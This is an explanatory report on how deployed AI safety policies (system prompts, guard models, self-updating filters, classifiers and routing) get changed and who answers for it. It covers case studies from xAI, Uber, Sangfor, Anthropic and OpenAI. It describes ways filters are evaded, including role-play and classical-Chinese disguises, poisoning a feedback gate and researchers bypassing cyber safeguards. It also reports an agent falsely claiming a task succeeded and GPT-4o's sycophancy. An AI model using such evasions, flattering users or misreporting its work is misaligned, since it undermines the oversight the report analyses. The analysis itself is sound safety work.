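# Who is accountable when a model's safety policy is rewritten at deployment

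## Where a model's safety policy is kept and who can change it

Companies build large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, into chatbots, coding tools and services that read documents. A product's safety policy is the set of rules, written or learned, that determine which requests it answers, refuses, reroutes or reports. Engineers put part of the policy into the model during training and the rest outside it, in standing instructions, filters, stored rules and switches. Any component that enforces the policy is a safeguard. After release, a company can change the safeguards outside the model without retraining it, and some of these safeguards now rewrite themselves based on the traffic they screen.

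A company can test and describe a product under one set of rules and run it under another a week later. Responsibility for explaining the difference depends first on where the rules were kept, who could change them, and what record the change left.

### Model and system

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed. People use a system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. European law treats the two separately. In the amended text set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies both to companies that place AI systems on the market and to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems.

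In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. By that account, the fault was in text outside the model, which the company could remove without retraining.

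### The layers of a safety policy

Refusal training stores its part of a safety policy in the model's weights. Only a party that holds the weights and can afford to train them can change this part, which for a closed model means the laboratory that made it. Retraining is slow and costly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety trained into a model offers no second line of defence once an attacker gets past it. For these reasons, laboratories seldom change the weights of a deployed model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, starts from the observation that these parameters typically remain fixed. When a laboratory does release new weights, the change is usually well documented. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has an entry dated November 9, 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*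 and its own identifier, which a customer can record with each answer.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in plain text, that the model receives before the user's message. Whoever runs the application writes it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's updates to the prompt in its own Claude apps do not reach customers who call the model through its programming interface (API). Those customers write their own. Editing a prompt requires no training run, and the change takes effect as soon as the new text is in service. In May 2025, Newsday reported, an xAI employee altered Grok's instructions, and the chatbot began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI acknowledged that the change, made at 3:15 a.m., had bypassed its review process for prompts. In July, Grok malfunctioned without anyone editing its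 prompt. xAI said an update to upstream code had pulled in a set of discarded instructions, and the update ran for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Outsiders see only the edits that the company chooses to show. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated record of every revision. In July, xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a sentence in its prompt. The programmer Simon Willison soon searched the GitHub history for that sentence and did not find it; xAI was copying its prompts to the site by hand. Anthropic publishes dated entries for some models, but only one version of each current prompt. That version is used in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use versions that the company does not publish.

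Many systems add a guard model, a separate and usually small model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Some guard models take their rules from a written policy supplied with each message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models of this type, which interpret whatever policy the developer provides. Changing the safeguard then means editing a document, and small edits can have a large effect. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model at Uber that was given a list of the things a particular assistant may do. Sharpening the list's wording once, after a study of the model's mistakes, cut the share of forbidden messages that got through from 9.9 to 4.7 per cent on the paper's benchmark. Adding a second list, of forbidden things, cut that share to 2.0 per cent but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked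 from 3.6 to 8.2 per cent. The guard model's weights did not change at any point. Uber keeps a thorough record of its policies, saving each one as a fixed, numbered snapshot and logging the policy version with every decision.

A guard model also has weights, and because it is small, its owner can retrain it often. Ming and colleagues describe a filter with 1.7 billion parameters from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. An automated pipeline adapts it to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, while the older manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In this case, the supplier of the filter makes the changes. Each round produces a new version number, but nobody can tell what changed by reading the two sets of weights, so one has to run both versions on the same inputs.

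Rules can also accumulate in a memory that the guard model consults. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, leaves the guard model unchanged and gives it short rules derived from users' reports of its mistakes, such as "Sharing general or public information is appropriate even by professionals in confidential roles." Users in a sense edit these rules, since their reports of wrong refusals and other mistakes lead to changes, but they don't write the rules themselves. Each rule has a record of where it came from and how often later reports supported or contradicted it, which is more useful for tracing changes than a version number. But LiSA rebuilds the whole set from the accumulated reports at each periodic refresh, merging some rules and regenerating others, so an investigator could see last month's rules only if the operator had kept a copy.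 Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, not on live customers.

Thresholds are easy to overlook. A filter often computes a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that score counts. In LiSA, a general rule influences a decision only if confidence in it clears a threshold. Rules that allow and rules that refuse have separate thresholds, and an operator can move either without changing the guard model. Such a change takes seconds and leaves a record only if the software logs its settings. The person who makes it may not work for the company that built the product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives a hypothetical example in which a personnel department lowers the cut-off for its shortlist of job applicants through an interface the vendor provides. That cut-off is used to rank people, not to screen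 for harm, but changing a filter's threshold can likewise shift the system's risks without anyone altering its code or training data.

The last layer is routing, which sends a request to a different model. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and decides what they flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a less capable Opus model may answer a flagged request, such as one about offensive hacking or much of biology. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including web results, files and the memory of earlier chats, so material the user never typed can trigger the switch. App users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. API customers get no fallback until they set one up.

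Anthropic has changed this layer quickly and more than once. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI switched people to a weaker model without telling them. Within days, after researchers complained, the company said it would make the switch visible and give API customers a reason, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own tests. The new classifier went live on Anthropic's own platforms on August 6, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a while, customers using a model of the same name could therefore be under different policies, depending on the platform.

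### Who or what makes the change

The same edit can come about in different ways. Chen and colleagues split an update into three steps: proposing candidate changes, selecting one or none, and committing the selected change so that it governs later behaviour. Changes fall into three kinds, depending on who performs each step.

Some changes are made entirely by people, as with the xAI employee's edit in May 2025 or an employer moving a cut-off. Such a change can be careless or unauthorised, but somebody decided on it, and in principle one can ask them why.

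A machine can draft a policy change while a person decides whether to adopt it, as at Uber. A separate program groups the filter's errors and suggests new wording in a fresh draft, but it cannot relabel the evidence, approve its own proposal or change the policy in force. The draft must pass tests on examples held back from the drafting, and an independent human reviewer must approve every activation. Before the new policy takes full effect, it runs silently beside the old one on sampled traffic and then applies to a limited share of live decisions. The value of the approval depends on whether the reviewer can tell what the new wording will do, which is presumably why Uber adds so many checks around it.

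In a fully automatic change, no person approves the particular update. LiSA, as Kim and colleagues describe it, works this way. People choose the method and the thresholds beforehand. Users then submit corrections, the program uses them to rebuild the memory, and the new memory takes effect in the next round.

Sangfor's filter falls between the last two kinds. Its staff confirm that a new threat is real, and then the pipeline writes the training examples, retrains the filter, evaluates the result and returns the new version to production without anyone approving it. Staff take over if the pipeline cannot deal with the threat. For most purposes it makes sense to class the filter with the automatic changes. Both it and LiSA are self-updating safeguards, meaning that an automatic process revises their rules, memory or weights using deployment data.

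### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the government of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. People often use "accountable" to mean little more than "decent" or "open", and Bovens proposed this narrow definition after complaining that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions. Bovens had officials and public agencies in mind as actors, but the definition fits a company equally well.

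Two parts of Bovens's definition of accountability matter most here. The first is that the actor may face consequences, which distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. These consequences can include fines, a ruined reputation or a veto over the actor's next decision. The second is the forum, which must be a specific person or body. xAI was being transparent when it put its prompts on GitHub for the public to read and comment on. This can give a forum the information it needs, but it does not oblige xAI to answer anyone.

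Causing harm is different from being accountable for it. A retrained filter or a typing error can cause a wrong refusal, but neither can owe anybody an explanation. A minister, however, may have to answer to parliament for something an official did. Legal liability concerns whether the law makes a party pay compensation or bear some other penalty. It overlaps with accountability because a court is one place where a party can be held to account, and an order to pay is one possible consequence. But a company can settle a claim without explaining itself, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can often obtain both an explanation and redress.

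Bovens also stresses that actors account for their conduct after the fact. The records each layer leaves therefore matter a great deal. A company that cannot reconstruct which rules were in force on a given day can explain very little. Whether anyone can properly answer for a rule that no person chose is a harder question for liability law.

### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A software company uses the model to build a service that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The company buys a filter from a guardrail supplier, which sells safeguards separately from the model and the finished product. The filter is meant to keep applicants' health, religion and family plans out of the recommendations, and to catch instructions that applicants hide in their CVs to trick the model. An employer subscribes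 to the service, and its recruiters are the users. The filter updates itself, and when a recruiter marks one of its decisions as mistaken, the report is added to the data it uses to revise its rules.

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the official text of Article 3 of the AI Act, which has its own terms for some of these parties. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional capacity. Initially, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the screening system and the employer is the deployer, though under some legal tests a party that modifies a system can also become a provider. The applicants, who are subject to the decisions, are neither deployers nor users.

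Each company controls different layers. The laboratory can replace the weights and adjust any classifiers or routing of its own. The software company writes the system prompt, chooses which version of the model to call and decides which settings its customers can change. The guardrail supplier designed the process that revises the filter, and may or may not review the results. The employer can change the cut-offs it has access to. Its recruiters' reports also feed into the filter, though the recruiters probably don't think of reporting as editing anything.

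When the service turns down an applicant, its configuration at that moment produced the result. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompts, policies, filters, thresholds, stored memory and tools. Within days, any of the four companies may have changed its part of the configuration without telling the other three.

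## How safeguards rewrite themselves after deployment

Companies let safeguards update themselves because people keep finding ways past a filter that stays the same. Ming and colleagues measured the problem at Sangfor, which deployed a new version of its guard model on March 30, 2026. Over the next three months, they identified six kinds of request that the filter handled badly. Three disguised familiar harmful requests, for example by rewriting them in classical Chinese or presenting them as role-play. The other three involved subjects missing from the filter's training, such as help with gambling.

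Each filter's F1 score combines precision (P, the share of blocked messages that were harmful) with recall (R, the share of harmful messages that the filter blocked). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect filter scores 100. The March version scored 52 on gambling and 22 on false claims about which country a territory belongs to. Eight filters from other developers, none of which updates itself, also scored poorly, with none above 28 on the territorial claims.

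These figures probably exaggerate how quickly a filter becomes outdated, since the researchers chose the six threats because the filter was failing on them. The figures also combine two problems. Some users disguise requests that an existing rule forbids. Other content, such as a disputed claim about a border, gets through because no rule covers it, and someone has to decide to add one. Sangfor's ten categories of harm follow the content law where the product runs, and they include subversion of state power and damage to the national reputation. Some updates that appear to be catching up with attackers are therefore changes of policy.

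The practical case for automation is still strong. Sangfor's staff used to find each new attack, sort it, label examples and retrain the filter by hand, and they handled three or four new threats a month. The published alternatives automate much of this work. They differ in what the software rewrites and whether a person sees the result before it takes effect.

### Memory

LiSA leaves the guard model unchanged and gives it rules drawn from users' corrections. At the end of each period (one day in the tests), a larger model reads the new corrections and writes at most three general rules. Each rule is a recommendation to allow or refuse. The program then groups rules with nearly the same meaning and keeps the exact wording of one rule from each group.

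A general rule can be too broad. In the tests, it was acceptable to tell someone that a friend had attended an ordinary public lecture, but not if a fringe group had held it. When similar cases get different verdicts like this, the program writes two narrower rules, one for each verdict, and shows the guard model both.

General rules must also pass a confidence test. Kim and colleagues treat a rule's reliability as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first. After s supporting and c contradicting reports, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The program uses the rule only if the distribution's 5th percentile, the value that the true reliability has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding, is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, this percentile is 0.05 to the power 1/(s + 1), which is 0.549 after four supporting reports and 0.607 after five, so a rule needs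 at least five. A single contradiction raises the requirement to about seven supporting reports, and five contradictions raise it to about fifteen. If no general rule passes and no narrow one matches, the guard model decides alone, as it did on the first day.

In simulated runs of five to ten days, the method raised the average F1 on three sets of test cases from 82 to 96. The rules were much worse when a weaker model wrote them, and the final score fell to 91.5. An operator who switches to a cheaper rule-writing model therefore changes the safety policy, even without editing any rules.

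### Written rules and instructions

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, describe a system from the company Distyl AI that keeps its policy as a short list of written rules. Each rule is a prompt telling a small language model what to look for in a conversation. Once the rules are in service, the system improves them in a cycle of four steps:

1. It runs each new conversation past its own rules and past a general-purpose safety filter. If the general filter objects and none of the rules does, the system records a gap.
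2. For each gap, one model plays an attacker and tries out variations on the conversation, to see which get past the rules and which harmless ones set them off.
3. The system widens rules that let attacks through, narrows rules that raised false alarms, writes new rules for new patterns and merges duplicates.
4. It scores the new list against the old one and restores the old list if F1 has fallen.

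The system rewrites its safeguards without human involvement. In the one reported trial, on 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight gaps, generated 24 test cases from them and made five updates. Its F1 score rose from 86 to 93. The trial was very small, and the same model wrote the attacks, revised the rules and did the checking.

The fourth step automatically reverses bad updates, but it works only if the F1 score is right. Calculating F1 requires knowing which conversations were really harmful. The trial used a dataset that people had already labelled, but live conversations have no labels, and the paper does not explain where an operator would get them. The first step can fail too, because an attack that the general filter also misses never enters the loop, as Ming and colleagues object. Broadhurst and colleagues themselves list audit trails for regulated fields as an unsolved problem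 and leave versions with a human reviewer to future work.

Other systems rewrite much more than a list of rules. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps, for example by sending messages or changing records. The model doing the tasks stays fixed. After each task, a second model reads the full record and a verdict on whether the task ended safely and successfully. It may then edit five kinds of text: the safety prompt, a memory of past lessons, a set of written procedures, the rules on what the agent is allowed to do, and the guard policy. The guard policy tells the agent how to treat the guard model's verdicts, so editing it can change how the agent responds to a warning even though the guard model stays the same.

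In one example of such an edit, a user reported power cuts in the north of a city and asked the agent to deal with them. The agent noted that it could not tell which of three grids was the northern one, but tried to send a maintenance team to one of them anyway. It then reported success, although its own check showed that no team had gone out. From this, the second model wrote two lessons into memory, telling the agent not to change critical infrastructure while it is unsure of the target and to report what its checks show.

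SafeCoEvo keeps an unusually full record of its edits. Each edit must include the failure it addresses, the evidence, the root cause, the tasks it should fix, the harmless tasks it might disrupt, and a rule for judging later whether it worked. But before an edit takes effect, the software checks only its format and does not rerun earlier tasks. The recorded root cause is therefore a model's explanation, written before anyone knows whether the edit helps.

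The system also retrains the guard model's weights, less often, on its accumulated decisions, and penalises passing something unsafe more heavily than blocking something safe. Over 1,024 test tasks, with retraining halfway through, unsafe outcomes fell from 28 per cent under a fixed version of the safeguards to 14 per cent, and task success rose from 44 to 76 per cent. The verdicts that drove these gains came from the benchmarks' marking, whereas a live service would have to get them from users or another model.

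### Retraining the guard model

Sangfor's system, called SESG, has been the company's main way of updating its filter since April 2026. One round of it has the form

vₙ₊₁ = Train(vₙ, Filter(vₙ, Validate(Gen(Eₙ)))).

Reading the formula from the inside out, Eₙ is a file of evidence about a new threat. Gen writes training examples from that file, Validate checks them, and Filter selects mainly those that are difficult for the current guard model, vₙ. Train then produces the next version, vₙ₊₁. Ming and colleagues say that vₙ appears a second time because training starts from it, but in their detailed account, each round starts again from the original base model and trains on the examples kept from every round so far. Starting again from the base model is useful when a round goes badly, because the company can go back to the previous version without carrying over anything from the failed round.

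A round begins when staff confirm a threat. For a new disguise, they gather at least 30 examples from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. New subjects come up mainly through customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. Software also looks for subjects that nobody has named yet. It turns each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar training examples x′, and averages how far away they are:

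s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))].

The software counts a conversation as unusual if its score is higher than 99 per cent of the scores training examples get when compared with one another. It groups these conversations and passes a group to staff once it contains 30. Staff decide whether the group shows a new kind of harm, a harmless shift in what customers talk about, or noise.

Three programs built on language models carry out the remaining steps. The first writes about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the harmful requests use a new disguise, the program applies it to harmless requests too, so that the filter does not learn to block the style itself. If they cover a new subject, it also writes harmless examples on the same subject, such as advice against gambling.

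The second program checks the examples and their labels, then runs the current guard model on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the model gets wrong even once or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of the easy ones.

The third program trains the new version and applies a fixed test. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back to the first program. A version that scores at least 95 and drops no more than five points on any earlier threat goes into service. Any other version gets further training by trial and reward, aimed at the remaining errors. After a second failure, the case goes to staff.

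People act at two points, one of which is confirming a threat. When they do, they also confirm a line between harmful and harmless content, which is set out in the evidence file. The gambling file, for example, permits discussion of gambling as a social phenomenon and forbids anything that serves it. Because the later checks apply this line, whoever wrote it wrote the policy. Ming and colleagues mention in passing that new versions must clear a "release review", but they do not say who conducts it or what it can stop.

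Each round needs two hours of human work to confirm the threat and prepare the file. Writing the examples takes about five hours, checking them three and training six, bringing the total to 16. Two of the six published rounds needed the extra training stage, which adds eight hours. The manual process was much slower and reached the same or a slightly lower standard. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the example-writing models were weak.

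After six rounds, the filter scored above 96 on all six threats it had been failing on. Its general screening scores on six public tests changed by at most three points between the March version and the latest one, rising on five tests and falling on the other from 77.0 to 76.8. Each round leaves behind an evidence file, a set of training examples, and test scores. Sangfor could use these to explain why it retrained the filter, although nobody can determine the new rule by inspecting the filter's weights.

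### Versions that a person must approve

Uber's Persona Guardrail requires a human to review every change to its written policies. To change a policy already in use, staff clone it and edit the clone, leaving the frozen snapshot in service unchanged.

The new draft must then reach set thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on three pools of examples. One contains clear-cut cases that the filter should never get wrong, another contains attacks and borderline cases, and the third comes from live traffic. Live messages have no labels, so a stronger model judges them without seeing what the filter decided. People settle the cases where the two disagree and check a sample of the rest. Pal and colleagues stress that a disagreement is a reason to look and does not show that the filter was wrong. They do not publish the thresholds.

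A draft that passes and wins the reviewer's approval goes through the silent trial (shadow mode) and then the limited rollout. If it does worse than the old policy, staff stop the rollout and keep or restore the previous snapshot. They can do this easily because a policy is a settings file, separate from the software that runs the filter. In production, Uber reports blocking fewer than 1 per cent of legitimate messages and allowing fewer than 2 per cent of forbidden ones. Uber keeps one central list of common attack patterns for all its assistants, so a single new entry changes every assistant's policy.

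| Design | Human role | Speed | Undoing a change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: LiSA, from Kim and colleagues | Users report mistakes; nobody approves a rule | Daily in the tests | No rollback procedure described; unchanged guard model as fallback | Readable rules with their source reports and counts; old sets survive only if the operator saves them |
| Rule rewriting: Lattice, from Broadhurst and colleagues | None | No figure for a live cycle | Automatic if F1 falls | Readable rules; audit trail left to future work |
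| Rewriting of rules, prompts and permissions: SafeCoEvo, from Cheng and colleagues | None | Text after each task; guard weights periodically | Rollback is one permitted type of edit | Stated reason and evidence for each text edit |
| Retraining: SESG, from Ming and colleagues | Staff confirm threats and take over failures | 16 to 24 hours | Return to the previous version | Evidence file, training examples and scores; unreadable weights |
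| Approved versions: Persona Guardrail, from Pal and colleagues | A reviewer approves every activation | No figure given | Restore the previous snapshot | Readable policy, with its version logged for each decision |

Human approval and a good record tend to occur together here, though SafeCoEvo shows that one can exist without the other. Speed is harder to compare because Uber doesn't report how long a full cycle takes. It would be useful to know how much delay its reviews add, since delay is the main argument against them.

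### How the loops go wrong

Bad feedback is the obvious danger. Kim and colleagues tested it by reversing a random 20 per cent of the corrections, and LiSA's score fell from 96 to 92. Without the confidence gate it fell to 85, so the gate helps. But real errors often don't cancel out as random ones tend to, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that live reports may be correlated or systematically wrong.

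The five-report gate is also easier to pass than it appears. When the program creates a rule, it counts every report from that day whose correction points the same way as support, whatever the report was about. Five people complaining about unrelated refusals could therefore get a new permissive rule through the gate overnight. A group could exploit this to loosen the filter, but it could also happen without bad intentions. In the hypothetical hiring service, several recruiters might be annoyed that the filter hides a career break for parental leave, and each might mark the decision as a mistake. The software cannot distinguish their reports from honest corrections, which in a sense they are.

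Sangfor's researchers keep the human confirmation step partly to make the loop hard to poison. Uber limits how many examples can come from any one source. It also keeps variants of the same attack campaign in one pool, either the one used to draft changes or one used to test them, so that a campaign cannot both prompt a change and help it pass.

A filter can also err consistently in one direction on a given topic. On gambling, Sangfor's March version caught only 43 per cent of harmful requests. On role-play it caught 97 per cent, but it also blocked 67 per cent of harmless ones. To correct such errors, Ming and colleagues retrain the filter on a mix of difficult and easy examples, with more of the easy ones taken from the side that the filter already handles well. Using only the difficult examples gave an F1 score eight or nine points lower. They explain that difficult examples cluster on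 the side where the filter errs, so a batch made up only of them is lopsided. Training on the whole batch worked about as well as their method, so the main benefit of selecting examples is a smaller training set.

Filters that are updated in response to user complaints probably become more permissive over time, because users have a reason to report the refusal of a legitimate request but usually have none to report an answer that the filter should have blocked. LiSA's tests could not reveal this effect, because the simulation reported every mistake of both kinds.

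Retraining can also destroy skills a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. SESG guards against this by training on all the retained examples each time and by testing each new version on every earlier threat before release. The release test compares a new version only with the one before it and would allow a loss of five points each round, so losses over several rounds could add up to a serious decline. That has not happened so far, and the model still scored 96 on the first of the six threats after the last round. But the release test covers only the threats SESG has dealt with, not general screening. In the fourth round, the score on a public moderation test fell from 77.8 to 73.8, and the version still passed. The score recovered in the next round.

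An update can do harm even when all the feedback behind it was accurate. The central point of Chen and colleagues' survey is that a lesson valid in one setting can become unsafe when the system applies it more widely. A successful update, they write, has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". SafeCoEvo's results fit this pattern. About 60 per cent of the tasks it learned from involved deliberate attacks on the agent. On 200 new tasks of that kind, unsafe outcomes fell from 20 per cent to none. On 100 new tasks about ordinary safety, they rose from 17 per cent under the fixed version to 23 per cent after the updates. Further retraining of the guard model brought the figure back to 17 per cent, so the learning produced no net safety gain on those tasks. A difference of six tasks in 100 could be chance, but an operator who looked only at the combined score would have seen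 a large improvement and missed the increase in unsafe outcomes on ordinary tasks.

The hardest failure to detect occurs when one update affects the evidence for the next. In LiSA, a gate decides which general rules the program shows to the guard model, and only those rules can gain or lose support in use. Kim and colleagues say that their mathematical guarantee does not cover this effect. If a filter wrongly refuses a certain kind of question for long enough, users may also stop asking it, and so stop making the complaints that would have led to the rule being corrected.

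SESG has a similar problem. After each round it recalculates its measure of novelty, so a subject it has learned no longer stands out. If it learned the wrong lesson, the novelty search is unlikely to return to the subject, and the correction would have to come from a customer or staff.

Restoring an earlier version is a good remedy if someone notices the fault quickly, but a less complete one later. Suppose Sangfor found in its sixth round that the examples from the second had been wrong. Every version since then would have trained on them, and the next would too unless staff removed them and retrained. Going back to the first version would also discard four good updates. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful attempt proves an attack works, whereas a repair has to deal with every place where the bad lesson might become active again. They found little evidence in the 683 papers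 they surveyed on repairing what later updates had built on a bad one, or on whether a repair holds once the system starts learning again.

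## What laboratories change after release and what model cards record

The self-updating safeguards described in public so far belong to companies such as Sangfor or exist only in research papers. The laboratories that train the most capable models also revise their safeguards often, sometimes within days of a launch, but staff decided on each change in the cases they have described. They publish a long safety document for each major model, and some of the results in it depend on safeguards they later replace.

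### Repairing a model through its prompt

A laboratory that finds a fault shortly before a launch can often correct it in the system prompt and leave the retraining for later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that share one set of weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Anthropic lifts some of these for the small group of vetted organisations that use Mythos 5. In tests before the June 9 launch, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model had become slightly worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, although research has not shown that these reduce the urge. It was also more likely to describe people as depressed when they had not mentioned a diagnosis.

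Anthropic rewrote the system prompt for its own Claude apps to discourage these habits. In simulated conversations, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 96 per cent of the time with the app's prompt. The margins of error were 14 and 6 points, much smaller than the 38-point gap. Companies that use the model through the API get something like the lower figure unless they write their own instructions, which Anthropic encourages.

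The new prompt did not correct everything. The model sometimes agreed with users that self-harm was an effective way of coping. Instructions had less influence on this behavior, so Anthropic is considering addressing it in later training. The model may also still recommend an eating-disorder helpline that no longer operates, so the prompt in the apps directs people to a different one. A prompt can also give a model information about events after its training data ended. In August, Willison published a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt stating that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 in June and restored it in July.

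The software around a model can also change at launch. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex, its coding agent, to preserve and retrieve context, so a comparison of the agent before and after that launch reflects changes in both the model and the software.

### Fable 5's first three months

Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers more visibly than its prompt. At launch, the classifiers flagged requests involving hacking, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation (using one model's answers to train another), and Anthropic sent those requests to Opus 4.8. The company accepted that the classifiers would catch many harmless requests because making them more precise would have delayed the release, and it promised to narrow them later. They triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

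Under the hidden safeguard against building rival AI, Fable 5 at launch still answered flagged requests itself, but less effectively. Two blog posts, Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted the system card's original description. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A visible version soon replaced the hidden safeguard and sends those requests to Opus 4.8.

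A more serious dispute began on June 12. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the cyber safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

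Anthropic maintains that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day with the same weights and a stricter safety policy.

The biology update of August 2026 went in the other direction. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its written rules on what to allow and block, to describe the permitted uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. Anthropic describes these steps but does not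 identify who approved the result.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with new weights and another policy change. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it would allow vulnerability discovery, the general kind of task that had led to the suspension in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had tightened its policy on this kind of work and then relaxed it in under three months, and both decisions may have been reasonable.

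### Policies written by the deployer

OpenAI leaves the choice of safety policy to whoever runs gpt-oss-safeguard. The model gives its reasoning with each verdict. OpenAI published the weights in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, so deployers can run the model on their own machines. When they do, OpenAI has no record of which policy they are using or when they last changed it.

OpenAI said in its 2025 announcement that it uses a similar model internally. When it launches a new product, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. It also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI can publish test results for the policies it tried, but those results do not automatically apply to a policy that a bank or a games company wrote last week.

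### When the change is in the weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with training that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

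OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains why the company shipped the update. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later concluded that user ratings, used as a training signal, had probably weakened another signal that had kept the flattery in check.

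OpenAI could not remove the flattery from GPT-4o's new weights the way an engineer can delete a bad sentence from a prompt, so it withdrew the whole update, including whatever had improved. It could do this quickly because it still had the old weights. The same product name can also refer to different weights. OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the name, and it admitted that its release notes had not given enough information about them.

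### Who has to approve a change

The laboratories' safety frameworks are voluntary policies on the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. They mostly do not cover changes to how a chatbot discusses self-harm or eating disorders, even when those changes loosen a safeguard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) requires a Risk Report on the company's models and safeguards every three to six months. After each report, Anthropic must either keep to what it described or record noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Anthropic can therefore loosen a safeguard and explain the change publicly some months later.

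Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. The officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which might include a major change to a classifier. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other companies are already creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

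The policy sets a minimum standard for protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first generation of similar classifiers, and to maintain or improve its other protections. The August biology update had to meet this standard, but it could still narrow the range of blocked questions, since a classifier can cover fewer subjects and remain just as hard to trick. Anthropic decides, at least initially, whether an update meets the standard.

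Earlier versions were more rigid. The original policy tied each level of capability to a required set of protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2025 version also called for Anthropic to review and reapprove its safeguards at least once a year, according to a comparison of safety frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation. Under the current policy, Anthropic reports publicly on its safeguards more often but has more freedom to choose them.

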